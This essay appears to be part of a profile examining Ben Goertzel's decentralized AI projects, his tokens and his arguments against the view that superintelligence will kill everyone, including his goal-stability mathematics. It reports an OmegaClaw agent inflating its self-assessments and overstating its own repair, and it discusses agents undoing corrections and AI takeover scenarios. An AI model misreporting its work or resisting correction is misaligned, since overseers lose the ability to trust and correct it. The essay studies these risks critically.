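For example, a program that advises farmers might receive a photograph of a diseased leaf and pay an image-recognition program in another country to identify the disease. That program might in turn pay a third to clean up the picture. None of them would need information about who wrote the others. Goertzel would have liked the AI programs themselves to run on the blockchain, but they do not, because blockchains were much too slow.

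The network had a working platform when he described it, but only 50 to 100 AIs, far too few for the society of minds he had imagined. By 2024 some of its sound and music applications had hundreds of thousands of users, but he told The Jim Rutt Show that neither SingularityNET nor its partner Fetch had yet produced much intelligence from programs working together. Most AI developers also did not know how to run their programs on their own machines and preferred to pay somebody to do it, so both networks began buying servers to host them. Developers can still go elsewhere, but a network is less decentralized when most of its programs run on its founders' machines.

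### Building something that is hard to ban

Goertzel distrusts central control by elites and companies as well as by presidents. He told Fridman that a small elite may begin with good intentions, but as it grows it develops internal politics and gains members who are open to bribery. His example of a company was 23andMe, which collected its customers' DNA and gave the drug company GlaxoSmithKline exclusive rights to use it. Customers could in principle have pooled the same data for any researcher to use, but only the company knew who they were. He thought Linux was a better example to follow, because the free operating system has done a lot of good in poor countries, whatever the faults of the people who run it. He has kept using this comparison, and the TWIML AI Podcast's *Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?* reports that he wants AGI to spread as the internet or Linux did.

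Goertzel also wants decentralized AI to spread before governments can stop it. Napster and BitTorrent let people copy music directly from one another, and by the time the authorities responded, a generation had grown up baffled by the idea of paying for it. He hopes regulators will likewise have to live with decentralized AI. SingularityNET's official marketplace has to obey the law, and he joked that listing an Iranian programmer's work there might bring armed agents to his house. But anybody can use the underlying protocol, so someone in Iran could open another marketplace.

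Unfortunately, that defence works as well against a good government as against a bad one. If a program on the network turns out to help people make biological weapons, no company can withdraw every copy. Goertzel counts the absence of a single responsible company among the differences that decentralization makes. This is a serious problem for his position, because he told Shapira that even AI less capable than a human could kill everybody.

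Attackers could also use freely available AI against computer systems. Goertzel told Shapira that the security risks from language models made the need for better defences clearer. He liked his friend Steve Omohundro's proposal to replace the world's software with programs mathematically proven to behave as intended. But he complained that the work was going slowly because the world was spending its resources on rival chatbots and killer robots.

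Better software would not protect people from a disease. For dangers of that kind, the number of groups with access matters a great deal, because a single group might be enough to cause the harm.

### The ASI Alliance, OpenBGI and the tokens

In 2024 SingularityNET and Fetch joined with Ocean Protocol, a data-sharing network, to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance). They remained separate organisations but agreed to merge their cryptocurrency tokens into one. A shared token gives its holders a reason to want all the members to do well. Goertzel said he and Trent McConaghy of Ocean had talked for years about working together, but not much had come of it. CUDOS, which supplies computing power, later voted to join the alliance.

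The alliance has since been building its own blockchain, the ASI Chain. In a conversation published by UX Magazine, Goertzel said that an early version for developers was running. He added that his team should have built a decentralized AI economy this way in 2017, when "we were too ignorant to do it". He told Shapira to expect the full launch around the end of 2026.

OpenBGI, where BGI stands for beneficial general intelligence, is the newest part of the plan. Goertzel said in 2026 that he was launching it because his work needed far more computing power and more people. It has a commercial half and a non-profit half, set up the way he thinks OpenAI should have been. His team was trying to write agreements that would stop the commercial half from overpowering the non-profit half once AGI arrives. OpenBGI will develop Hyperon and predictive coding, publish the code, sell services to businesses,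 and probably be SingularityNET's biggest customer. Goertzel does not expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic, but he hopes to make up the difference with volunteer programmers and spare capacity on people's phones and laptops.

Rutt, who disclosed that he owned some of the tokens, had heard pitches for many decentralized projects and concluded that they would not work because they were slow and awkward. Goertzel largely agreed. He said in 2024 that people used crypto networks for little besides trading cryptocurrencies, and that decentralized systems were, for the time being, less efficient and harder to use than ordinary ones. He plans to build an AI so much better than its rivals that customers will not care what it runs on. McConaghy had more faith in the tokens. He pointed out that Bitcoin began as a program by one person or a small team and became an enormous computing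 network because it pays people to run it. Tokens can therefore attract machines, but Bitcoin's machines all do the same simple job, and nobody has yet shown that paying programs to cooperate will make them intelligent.

The tokens also give Goertzel's organisations a financial stake in what he predicts. SingularityNET kept some of them from its original sale in 2017 and uses them to pay developers. If a customer pays $500 a month for an OpenBGI assistant, he expects the system to convert the money into ASI tokens behind the scenes, which would increase demand for them. So predictions that AGI is near, and arguments that it should run on a decentralized network, are good for the token. Its reported value has still fallen. Rutt put the combined value of the merged tokens at about $4.2 billion in 2024, and Shapira gave a figure of $541 million in 2026.

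Shapira asked how the token paid for research, but not whether it affected Goertzel's judgement. Goertzel joked that "hype goes faster than technology", since creating a token called ASI is easier than creating the real thing. The best evidence that the token did not shape his support for decentralized AI is that he already held this view in the 1990s, long before he had any tokens to sell. His optimism about the network's prospects is harder to defend in this way.

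### What would keep the peace?

Shapira's main objection to decentralization was that he could not picture what would keep many independent groups in balance if they all had AI far more powerful than any human.

Goertzel answered first for the time after superintelligence arrives, when he expects the machines to form a "mindplex", something between a mind and a society. He says Eliezer Yudkowsky, now a leading pessimist about AI, invented the word for him many years ago. People have to squeeze their thoughts into speech or email, but AIs could exchange parts of their minds directly, so they could understand one another and coordinate much better. He added that agents who share their ideas can solve more hard problems than agents who hide theirs, so cooperation is more efficient than conflict.

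That may be true of the group without giving each member a reason to cooperate. Suppose two AIs can each share their discoveries or hide them. If both share, each gains 3. If both hide, each gains 1. If only one shares, it gains nothing and the other gains 4. The pair does best when both share, with a total of 6, but each AI gains more by hiding its discoveries, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Goertzel's best reply is that minds that could inspect one another would find it hard to cheat, but they would first have to agree to be inspected. He accepted that a mindplex could be malevolent, and his hopes for a good one depend on whether the AIs in it care about people.

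The mindplex comes after the period that worries him most. Shapira asked whether one of these independent AIs might go rogue and try to conquer the rest, and Goertzel said he thought this was more likely before superintelligence than after it. He offered no mechanism for keeping the balance in the meantime. He argued only that a few rival governments with AGIs would be worse.

The speed he expects makes this harder. On The Jim Rutt Show he said that if superintelligence follows AGI within weeks, the first AGI will become the first superintelligence, because no other will have time to appear. If it takes two years, several different AGIs may grow up together. He estimates that the first big jump will take six to twelve months, which leaves rather little time for that. He could reply that many people would be running copies of Hyperon, so no single owner would control the first superintelligence.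 But nobody could make all the copies improve themselves at the careful pace he hopes for, and an owner who feared falling behind would have a strong reason to hurry.

### Why he would speed things up

Shapira also offered Goertzel an imaginary dial that would speed up or slow down all AI research equally. Goertzel said that he would "hope for a better dial", one that distinguished between good projects and bad ones, but that he would speed everything up if this were the only dial available. He argued that his own group can get to AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway, so doubling everyone's speed would bring AGI sooner without changing who gets there first.

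Goertzel placed himself closer to "d/acc" than to "e/acc". E/acc, or effective accelerationism, favours developing technology as fast as possible. The *d* in d/acc can stand for decentralized, defensive or democratic, and its supporters want to speed up the technologies that spread power or protect people. Goertzel added that decentralized projects can be bad as well. But he also thinks delay harms people. Shapira read out a 2010 post in which Goertzel wrote that anyone who avoids building beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases and greatly lengthen human life.

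The argument about the dial depends on his being ahead. Suppose his group would finish in four years and its nearest rival in six. At double speed, the two would finish in two and three years. He would still win, but his lead would shrink from two years to one, and everyone else would have half as long to prepare. If the rival is ahead, turning up the dial would bring forward the outcome he fears, in which a company or government that cares mainly about its own wealth and power builds the first AGI.

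Goertzel argues that his team is ahead because the ideas language models lack already exist in older AI research, and his team has spent decades learning to combine them while the big companies concentrate on products. But he also says he needs much more computing power, and his most promising system still gets most of its ability from language models. Speeding up AGI development would be a bad bet for someone who accepts his account of the danger but is less confident in Hyperon.

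## Why he rejects the argument that superintelligence will probably kill everyone

Goertzel agrees with the pessimists that AI could kill everyone. He told Shapira in 2026 that the AI would not need to be as clever as a person to do this. His example was a future version of Claude Code connected to American military systems, where one bad piece of code might give it control of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But he rejects the further claim that building superintelligence will probably end this way.

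### "π percent"

Shapira asked Goertzel for his P(doom), the probability of such a catastrophe. Goertzel said nobody has a rational way to estimate it, but if he had to pick a number he would pick "π percent", since pi is a very nice number. Shapira asked whether less than 0.01% would be reasonable. Goertzel thought that was optimistic about geopolitics. He said the danger is higher than that even without AGI, because there would still be nuclear arms, advanced bioweapons and nanotechnology, and warlike people running major countries.

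Shapira then asked Goertzel how likely a catastrophe of any kind was by 2100. He argued that AGI may be worth a desperate gamble if the world is 80% likely to destroy itself anyway, but that people should be more careful if the figure is 10%. Goertzel again declined to give a number, and said that one would not change anything he does.

Refusing to give a precise number is reasonable, but the argument about a world without AGI needs at least a rough comparison, because knowing that both worlds are dangerous doesn't show which is more dangerous. Suppose a world without AGI has a 10% chance of destroying itself, and AGI would remove this danger but has a 20% chance of killing everyone first. Building AGI would then double the risk. If the world without AGI had a 40% chance of destroying itself, building AGI would halve the risk.

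Goertzel has another reason for not needing a number. In "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", a 2010 essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) republished, he wrote that humanity will not voluntarily halt technological progress. If AGI is coming anyway, the useful comparison is between an AGI built with care and one built without it. This is a stronger position, but the dangers of a world without AGI don't support it, because it assumes that AGI will be built.

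### The argument he is answering

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, makes the pessimists' case that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different sets of goals could produce the same good behaviour. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraception. A superintelligence whose goals were slightly wrong would not have to hate people to kill them, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, which people also need.

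One premise of the argument is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, so nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to work out that killing people is wrong and stop. The thesis does not predict which goals a real machine will have.

On Doom Debates, Shapira separated three claims that people often run together, and Goertzel answered each of them:

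| Claim | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence with terrible values is possible | Probably true |
| Such systems are common among all possible minds | Unsure |
| People will build one | The only question that matters |

Goertzel argues that developers will start from human culture and human goals, not pick a mind at random. He is willing to suppose that a random mind would not care about people, but he compared worrying about this to fearing that a random child would not love him, when "my kids are not random kids".

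A few minutes earlier, he had called the orthogonality thesis "a very dishonest and misleading idea". That is hard to reconcile with granting that a superintelligence with terrible values is possible, because that possibility is the whole thesis. He seems to be objecting instead to people who infer that such a superintelligence is likely because it is possible, a complaint he has made since 2010. The complaint is fair against anyone who treats the thesis as enough to predict extinction. But Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate argument about how training goes wrong, which concerns the minds that people will actually build.

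In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his response to the book, Goertzel hardly deals with that argument. He accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. The first reader to comment pointed out that their thesis covers only superintelligence built with something like current technology. That limit matters for Goertzel in particular, because he also thinks current methods are the wrong ones.

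The essay does offer some evidence that intelligence and kindness go together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and earthworms, and tend to be warmer. Humans extend compassion more widely than most other mammals do. But mammals also nurse their young, and many live in groups, which could explain the warmth. Octopuses are also clever, but they mostly live alone and sometimes eat one another.

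His other example is language models, whose behaviour companies can influence through training. This is odd evidence against orthogonality, since a company that can train a model towards good values can presumably train it towards bad ones. In *Goals That Grow Back*, written in July 2026, Goertzel himself writes that a language model with a goal in its prompt "could just as easily pursue the opposite prompt", apart from safeguards that people can usually get around. So he seems to accept something close to orthogonality for current AI but reject it for the kind he hopes to build.

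Shapira also described the danger as a conflict over outcomes. AIs are getting better at steering the world towards their goals, everyone lives on the same "game board", and one player's success can be another's defeat. Goertzel called this childish. He thinks a superintelligence will care as little about achieving goals as he does about beating his five-year-old daughter at freeze tag, which he could do. But his daughter is safe because he loves her, and a superintelligence with no interest in beating people could still harm them while doing something else.

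### Raising a kind machine

Goertzel plans to make compassion one of an AGI's main goals from the start and then raise the AGI well. He was already arguing in 2010 that an AI would learn human values best by interacting with people, because those values are too fuzzy and changeable to write down. He proposed starting with artificial toddlers and robot maids.

Goertzel told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 that he was not fearful by temperament, but that nobody could be sure what a machine ten times as clever as a person would do, any more than his dog could predict his plans for the next day. He thought the best anyone could do was to bias it towards kindness. He said people should treat AIs as they treat their children and do loving, useful things alongside them, so that the machines learn intuitively what compassion is. Robots that worked as teaching assistants or nurses would be ideal for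 this, in his view, and the Sophia robot looked like a chance to try it.

People responded to the robot Sophia with empathy, but it did not learn empathy from them. Goertzel said that robots are always broken and that audiences wanted Sophia to chat about sport and the weather, which it had no experience of. His team set its larger ambition for the robot aside for a time and gave it a mixture of hand-written rules and neural networks.

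By 2026 he had explained more fully how to create an AGI that helps people. He said it needs motivation at its core, an ability to understand itself and others, and top-level goals that include helping others. People would then raise it by working with it on things that do some good. As evidence that upbringing works, he mentioned that his three adult children are "pretty nice people". He told Shapira that all this was a major feat of engineering, but probably no harder than building a bridge or a laptop. He expected more trouble from politics and fundraising.

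Shapira objected that it is hard to know how much of a child's compassion is inborn. Goertzel agreed that the capacity is inborn and that upbringing only brings it out, and said that designers would have to supply it in an AI. This undermines most of the analogy, because parents can rely on a capacity that evolved over millions of years, while Goertzel's team would have to design it. When he spoke to Shapira, the team had not yet fitted OmegaClaw with the goal system he had in mind.

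Today's language models are another reason to doubt that good values are fairly easy to instil. The companies that make them have enormous resources and a strong commercial incentive to make them behave well, yet Goertzel himself writes that people can generally get around the safeguards.

Goertzel answers that these companies are building the wrong sort of system. He told Shapira that the mainstream industry was not following his recipe, and he contrasted an AI with motivation at its core with "a shallow agentic wrapper around a next token predictor". On that view, the weakness of the companies' safeguards is not evidence against Hyperon. The reply is consistent, but it also means that the successes of language models are not evidence for Hyperon, and Goertzel had cited their trainability as a hint that machines can learn values. OmegaClaw also relies on a language model, so it could reproduce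 any bad behavior in that model.

### Would it stay kind?

Goertzel told Shapira that he had a "reasonably rigorous" mathematical argument that a compassionate AGI with the right architecture would probably remain compassionate as it rewrote its own code. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) sets out the approach but only sketches the proofs.

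A metagoal is a goal about the system's own goals. The simplest one in the paper tells the system to make each change to its goals smaller than the last by a fixed factor:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), where c is less than 1.

Here G(t) is the system's set of goals at time t, N is a fixed interval, and d measures how far apart two sets of goals are. Suppose c is 0.5 and the first change has a size of 8. The next changes must be smaller than 4, 2, 1 and so on, so all the changes total less than 16 and the goals settle. If c is 0.9, the goals still settle, but the total could approach 80, so they would perhaps end up far from where they began.

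Random events will keep disturbing a real system, so Goertzel works with probabilities. He defines an operation, F, that turns the probabilities of the system's possible states in one period into those for the next. He argues that the metagoal should make F a contraction on average, meaning it brings any two starting points closer together. The contraction mapping theorem then implies that F has exactly one fixed point, a pattern of probabilities that it leaves unchanged, and that the system approaches this pattern wherever it starts. The goals would keep fluctuating slightly, but the overall pattern would stay the same.

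This argument has a gap, because the metagoal compares a system with its own past, whereas a contraction compares two different starting points. Two copies of an AGI, one kind and one cruel, could each halve their goal changes at every step. Both would obey the metagoal, yet they could settle on quite different goals, so F would not have brought them together. If F did bring them together, that would not help Goertzel either, because the kind copy and the cruel one would end up with the same pattern of goals, and it would make no difference which kind of AGI people had built.

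He needs a contraction that works only near kind goals. He described something like this to Shapira as an "attractor basin" of compassionate AGIs, which is like a valley where a ball rolls back to the bottom after a small push. Somebody would then have to show that the first AGI starts inside the valley and that no single rewrite can push it out. Goertzel's paper lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, the metagoal might be too weak, a rare extreme event might overwhelm it, or the system might gradually find ways around it.

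The paper also has a version of the argument for minds with vast resources. Such a mind would limit how much its goals could change in each period, and would simulate altered versions of itself before choosing one. This version uses Schauder's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point if the possible states stay within a range that a finite number of examples can roughly cover, any blend of two workable states is also workable, and small changes have small effects. The theorem does not show that the system will reach the fixed point, so Goertzel relies on the system's intelligent search to get close. Limiting how fast goals change also does not keep them near their starting point, since goals that move one unit a year can be 100 units away after a century.

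Nothing in either version concerns kindness, so if the mathematics worked, it would preserve cruel goals just as well. Goertzel admitted to Shapira that he has no argument that an AGI that starts out malevolent would become kind. He has tried to convince himself that it would, but failed.

He also has no proof for systems that are only about as intelligent as people. A superintelligence might be able to simulate how changing its code would affect the world, but a human-level system could not do this nearly as well. This gap is serious because it falls in the transition period he fears most. He said a proof would need a formal model of the human world, and that researchers cannot even get enough money to formalise all of known mathematics in the open.

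### Goals that repair themselves

In July 2026 Goertzel turned to a distinction he could test on existing systems, between storing a goal, keeping it stable and possessing it. A system possesses a goal if, after somebody deletes the goal's written statement, the rest of the system rebuilds it and acts on it again. An honest person possesses honesty in this sense, because the habit runs through their memories and relationships.

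He proposes to measure this by copying an agent, damaging the copy's goals in controlled ways and timing the recovery. The new theory covers accidental damage as well as deliberate changes, and how far the goals drift depends on whether repair keeps up. Suppose repair halves the distance from the intended goals between one change and the next, and each change and any accompanying damage add at most 4. An agent that starts at zero will never be more than 8 away, however many changes it makes. If repair is too slow, the goals can drift far from the intended ones through many steps that each look harmless. An important improvement over the 2024 metagoal is that the new theory measures the distance from the intended goals, not just the size of the latest change.

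A reader of the essay pointed out in a comment that the measure detects when an agent has moved away from its present goal, but not whether the move was damage or a justified correction. An agent that firmly held a mistaken goal might therefore treat its makers' correction as damage and undo it. That could make the problem of slightly wrong goals worse.

OmegaClaw already goes wrong in simpler ways. Goertzel told Shapira that it sometimes misunderstands what a user wants and does the wrong thing, and that it sometimes rewrites its own code so badly that it disables itself. At first it tried out changes on its running system, but now it tests them on a clone. This is a sensible precaution against crashes, though it is less likely to reveal a slow change in goals, or one that matters only in situations the clone never meets. Goertzel says a comparable system is much less interesting when it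 is cut off from the internet, so a clone in a closed test may not behave much like the real agent.

Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, his 2026 account of an OmegaClaw agent called Max Botnick, describes a subtler failure. A colleague asked the agent to check seven of its beliefs about itself. Five were inflated, and the agent's own check had found none of them. The agent said it kept its beliefs in separate compartments and could not see contradictions between them. It proposed regular audits, whether or not it suspected a problem. Goertzel was impressed, and he writes in the subtitle that the agent reprogrammed itself accordingly.

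The details are less impressive. The agent first wrote that a colleague's challenge had exposed the inflated beliefs, but later said that the colleague had caught only two. When Goertzel asked about the audits some days afterwards, it replied that it had built the parts but the scheduled audit system was "validated but dormant". Because the agent has a record of inflating its abilities, its account of its own repair is not reliable either. An outsider found what the agent could not, which is a good reason for people to keep checking such systems from outside.

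### What changed between the two essays

In the 2010 essay, Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the "Scary Idea", his name for the Singularity Institute's view that AGI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. (The Singularity Institute later became MIRI.) So he assembled one from four premises, and gave his opinion of each:

- **A random mind would probably not be friendly to people.** He found this plausible.
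- **Human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them would soon turn into something hostile.** He disagreed, because human values have changed throughout history and still take many forms.
- **A "hard takeoff", in which an AGI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, is fairly likely.** He thought it possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person.
- **A hard takeoff without a proof of safety would very probably be fatal.** He had no strong view of the odds.

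He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. The closest design he knew of was his own, GOLEM, which needed far too much computing power to build.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, debated the disagreement with Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). It opens with their shared views, including that humanity is on a risky course. John Clark, who knew both Goertzel and Yudkowsky from a 1990s mailing list, replied to the 2025 essay in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (2025), writing that he agreed with almost all of it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not appear to have answered the essay at length.

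Goertzel says the 2025 essay has largely the same upshot as the first, and its central complaint is the same. But between the two he lost an ally, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom he had listed in 2010 among the well-informed people who did not accept the Scary Idea. *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015) responded to Bostrom's book of the same name, which Goertzel summarized as calling for heavy regulation of advanced AI. By 2025 he was calling the book "anti-AGI".

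He also added decentralization to his safety argument, writing in 2025 that an AGI that thousands or millions of people help build and govern is much less likely to have narrow, destructive goals. Decentralization may protect against one owner's bad intentions, but it does not answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear goals that nobody intended. Such goals could come from a faulty training method, which a large group can use as easily as a single company.

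The biggest change is in how much time he expects there to be. In 2010 he wanted researchers to build early AGIs and study their ethics, and humanity then to decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. In 2025 he called halting development next to impossible, and if AGI climbs past human level as rapidly as he forecast in 2026, there will be at most a year to do that research and make that decision.
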